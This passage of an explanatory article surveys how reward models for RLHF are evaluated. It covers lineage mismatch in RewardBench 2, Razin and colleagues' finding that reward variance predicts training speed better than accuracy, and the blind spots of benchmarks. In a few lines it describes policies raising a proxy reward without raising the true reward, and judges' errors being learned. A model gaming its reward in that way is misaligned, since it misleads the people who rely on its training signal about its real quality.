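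Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, and it also dropped when they had trained on different kinds of prompts. Even a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for Tulu 3, although both descend from the same pretrained model. Reducing the KL penalty didn't remove the problem. The researchers advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished network.

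Other studies found both weak and strong links. Lai and colleagues compared generative judges and found a correlation of only 0.37 between a judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 and the quality of the policy it trained. The correlation was 0.95 for a measure that also required sound reasons for the verdict. However, the judges' accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that any correlation with accuracy would be hard to detect. When Wang and colleagues trained policies with three reward models, the policies' ranking on one conversation test matched the reward models' ranking by benchmark average, but three models are weak evidence of a link.

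### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than reinforcement learning results. Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

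Suppose a policy writes each of two responses half the time. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both models rank the responses correctly. But reinforcement learning raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average, which is 0.5 in both cases. The better response is 0.5 above average under the first model and 0.01 under the second, so the update is 50 times as strong under the first.

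Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Both $y$ and $y'$ are responses that the current policy generates, so a reward model can score good responses far above terrible ones and still have a low variance if the policy never generates the terrible ones. The researchers put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them, because multiplying every score by 10 would multiply the variance by 100.

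"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's responses, raised to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward too, however accurate the reward model is. The paper also proves, for an idealised policy that stores a separate number for every response, that a reward model which misranks almost every pair can still raise the true reward quickly if it scores one good response far above all the others.

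#### The experiment

To test this, the team used an existing reward model as the gold reward and a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They trained five reward models on gold labels, varying the share of training prompts whose responses came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback. They also flattened the gold reward, keeping the ranking of responses the same but shrinking the differences between their scores.

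| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy data | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy data | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy data | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No on-policy data | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
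| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Optimizing the flattened reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than optimizing less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, optimizing one of the trained reward models raised the gold reward more than optimizing the gold reward itself. Across the six reward models other than the gold reward, the improvement in gold reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

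The negative correlation is partly a product of the design, because one of the six, the flattened reward, combines perfect accuracy with the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues say the correlation won't always be negative. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. The table also supports using on-policy data. Reward models with more of it were better at separating the responses the policy writes, but they were less accurate on UltraFeedback, and accuracy of that kind is what a benchmark reports.

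In a second experiment, the team trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but not in the gold reward. A developer therefore can't tell from a single ranking which reward model to use. Variance under the policy might also help explain the lineage effect in *RewardBench 2*, though that paper didn't test this.

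### What the measures leave out

None of these measures can detect a mismatch with people who supplied no labels. The closest is Ouyang and colleagues' test on a left-out group of contractors, in which accuracy fell by 2.8 points. But those contractors had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions as the others, so the drop could be larger for people in general.

Pooled labels also don't show whether a network serves any particular person. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) instead tests how well reward models predict individuals' preferences. Its ranking of the models correlated at just 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N sampling and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. Personalised tests based on Chatbot Arena and PRISM did worse, with no correlation above 0.15.

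When judges overlook an error, a network scores higher on held-out accuracy if it overlooks the error too. Anthropic's workers often chose replies with dead links, so a network that gave such replies higher scores would predict their choices better. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who trained it, because this shows only that the model fits their judgements. The researchers had chosen the same text as the people who trained their models only 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on a sentiment task. Picking one of the four texts at random would give 25%.

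Correctness benchmarks detect such errors only when someone can check the answer, which rules out questions like advice on a difficult decision. Even a factual label in RewardBench 2 will be wrong if both language models miss the same mistake.

A fixed benchmark also can't contain the responses that a policy will discover during training. Researchers can check these directly by saving copies of the policy at several stages, having people compare them, and checking whether the real win rates match the predicted ones. If the average score rises by 1 point, people should prefer the newer copy about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues describe this as the rigorous way to test robustness. However, it requires new human judgements at every stage and can't reveal flaws that the judges don't notice.
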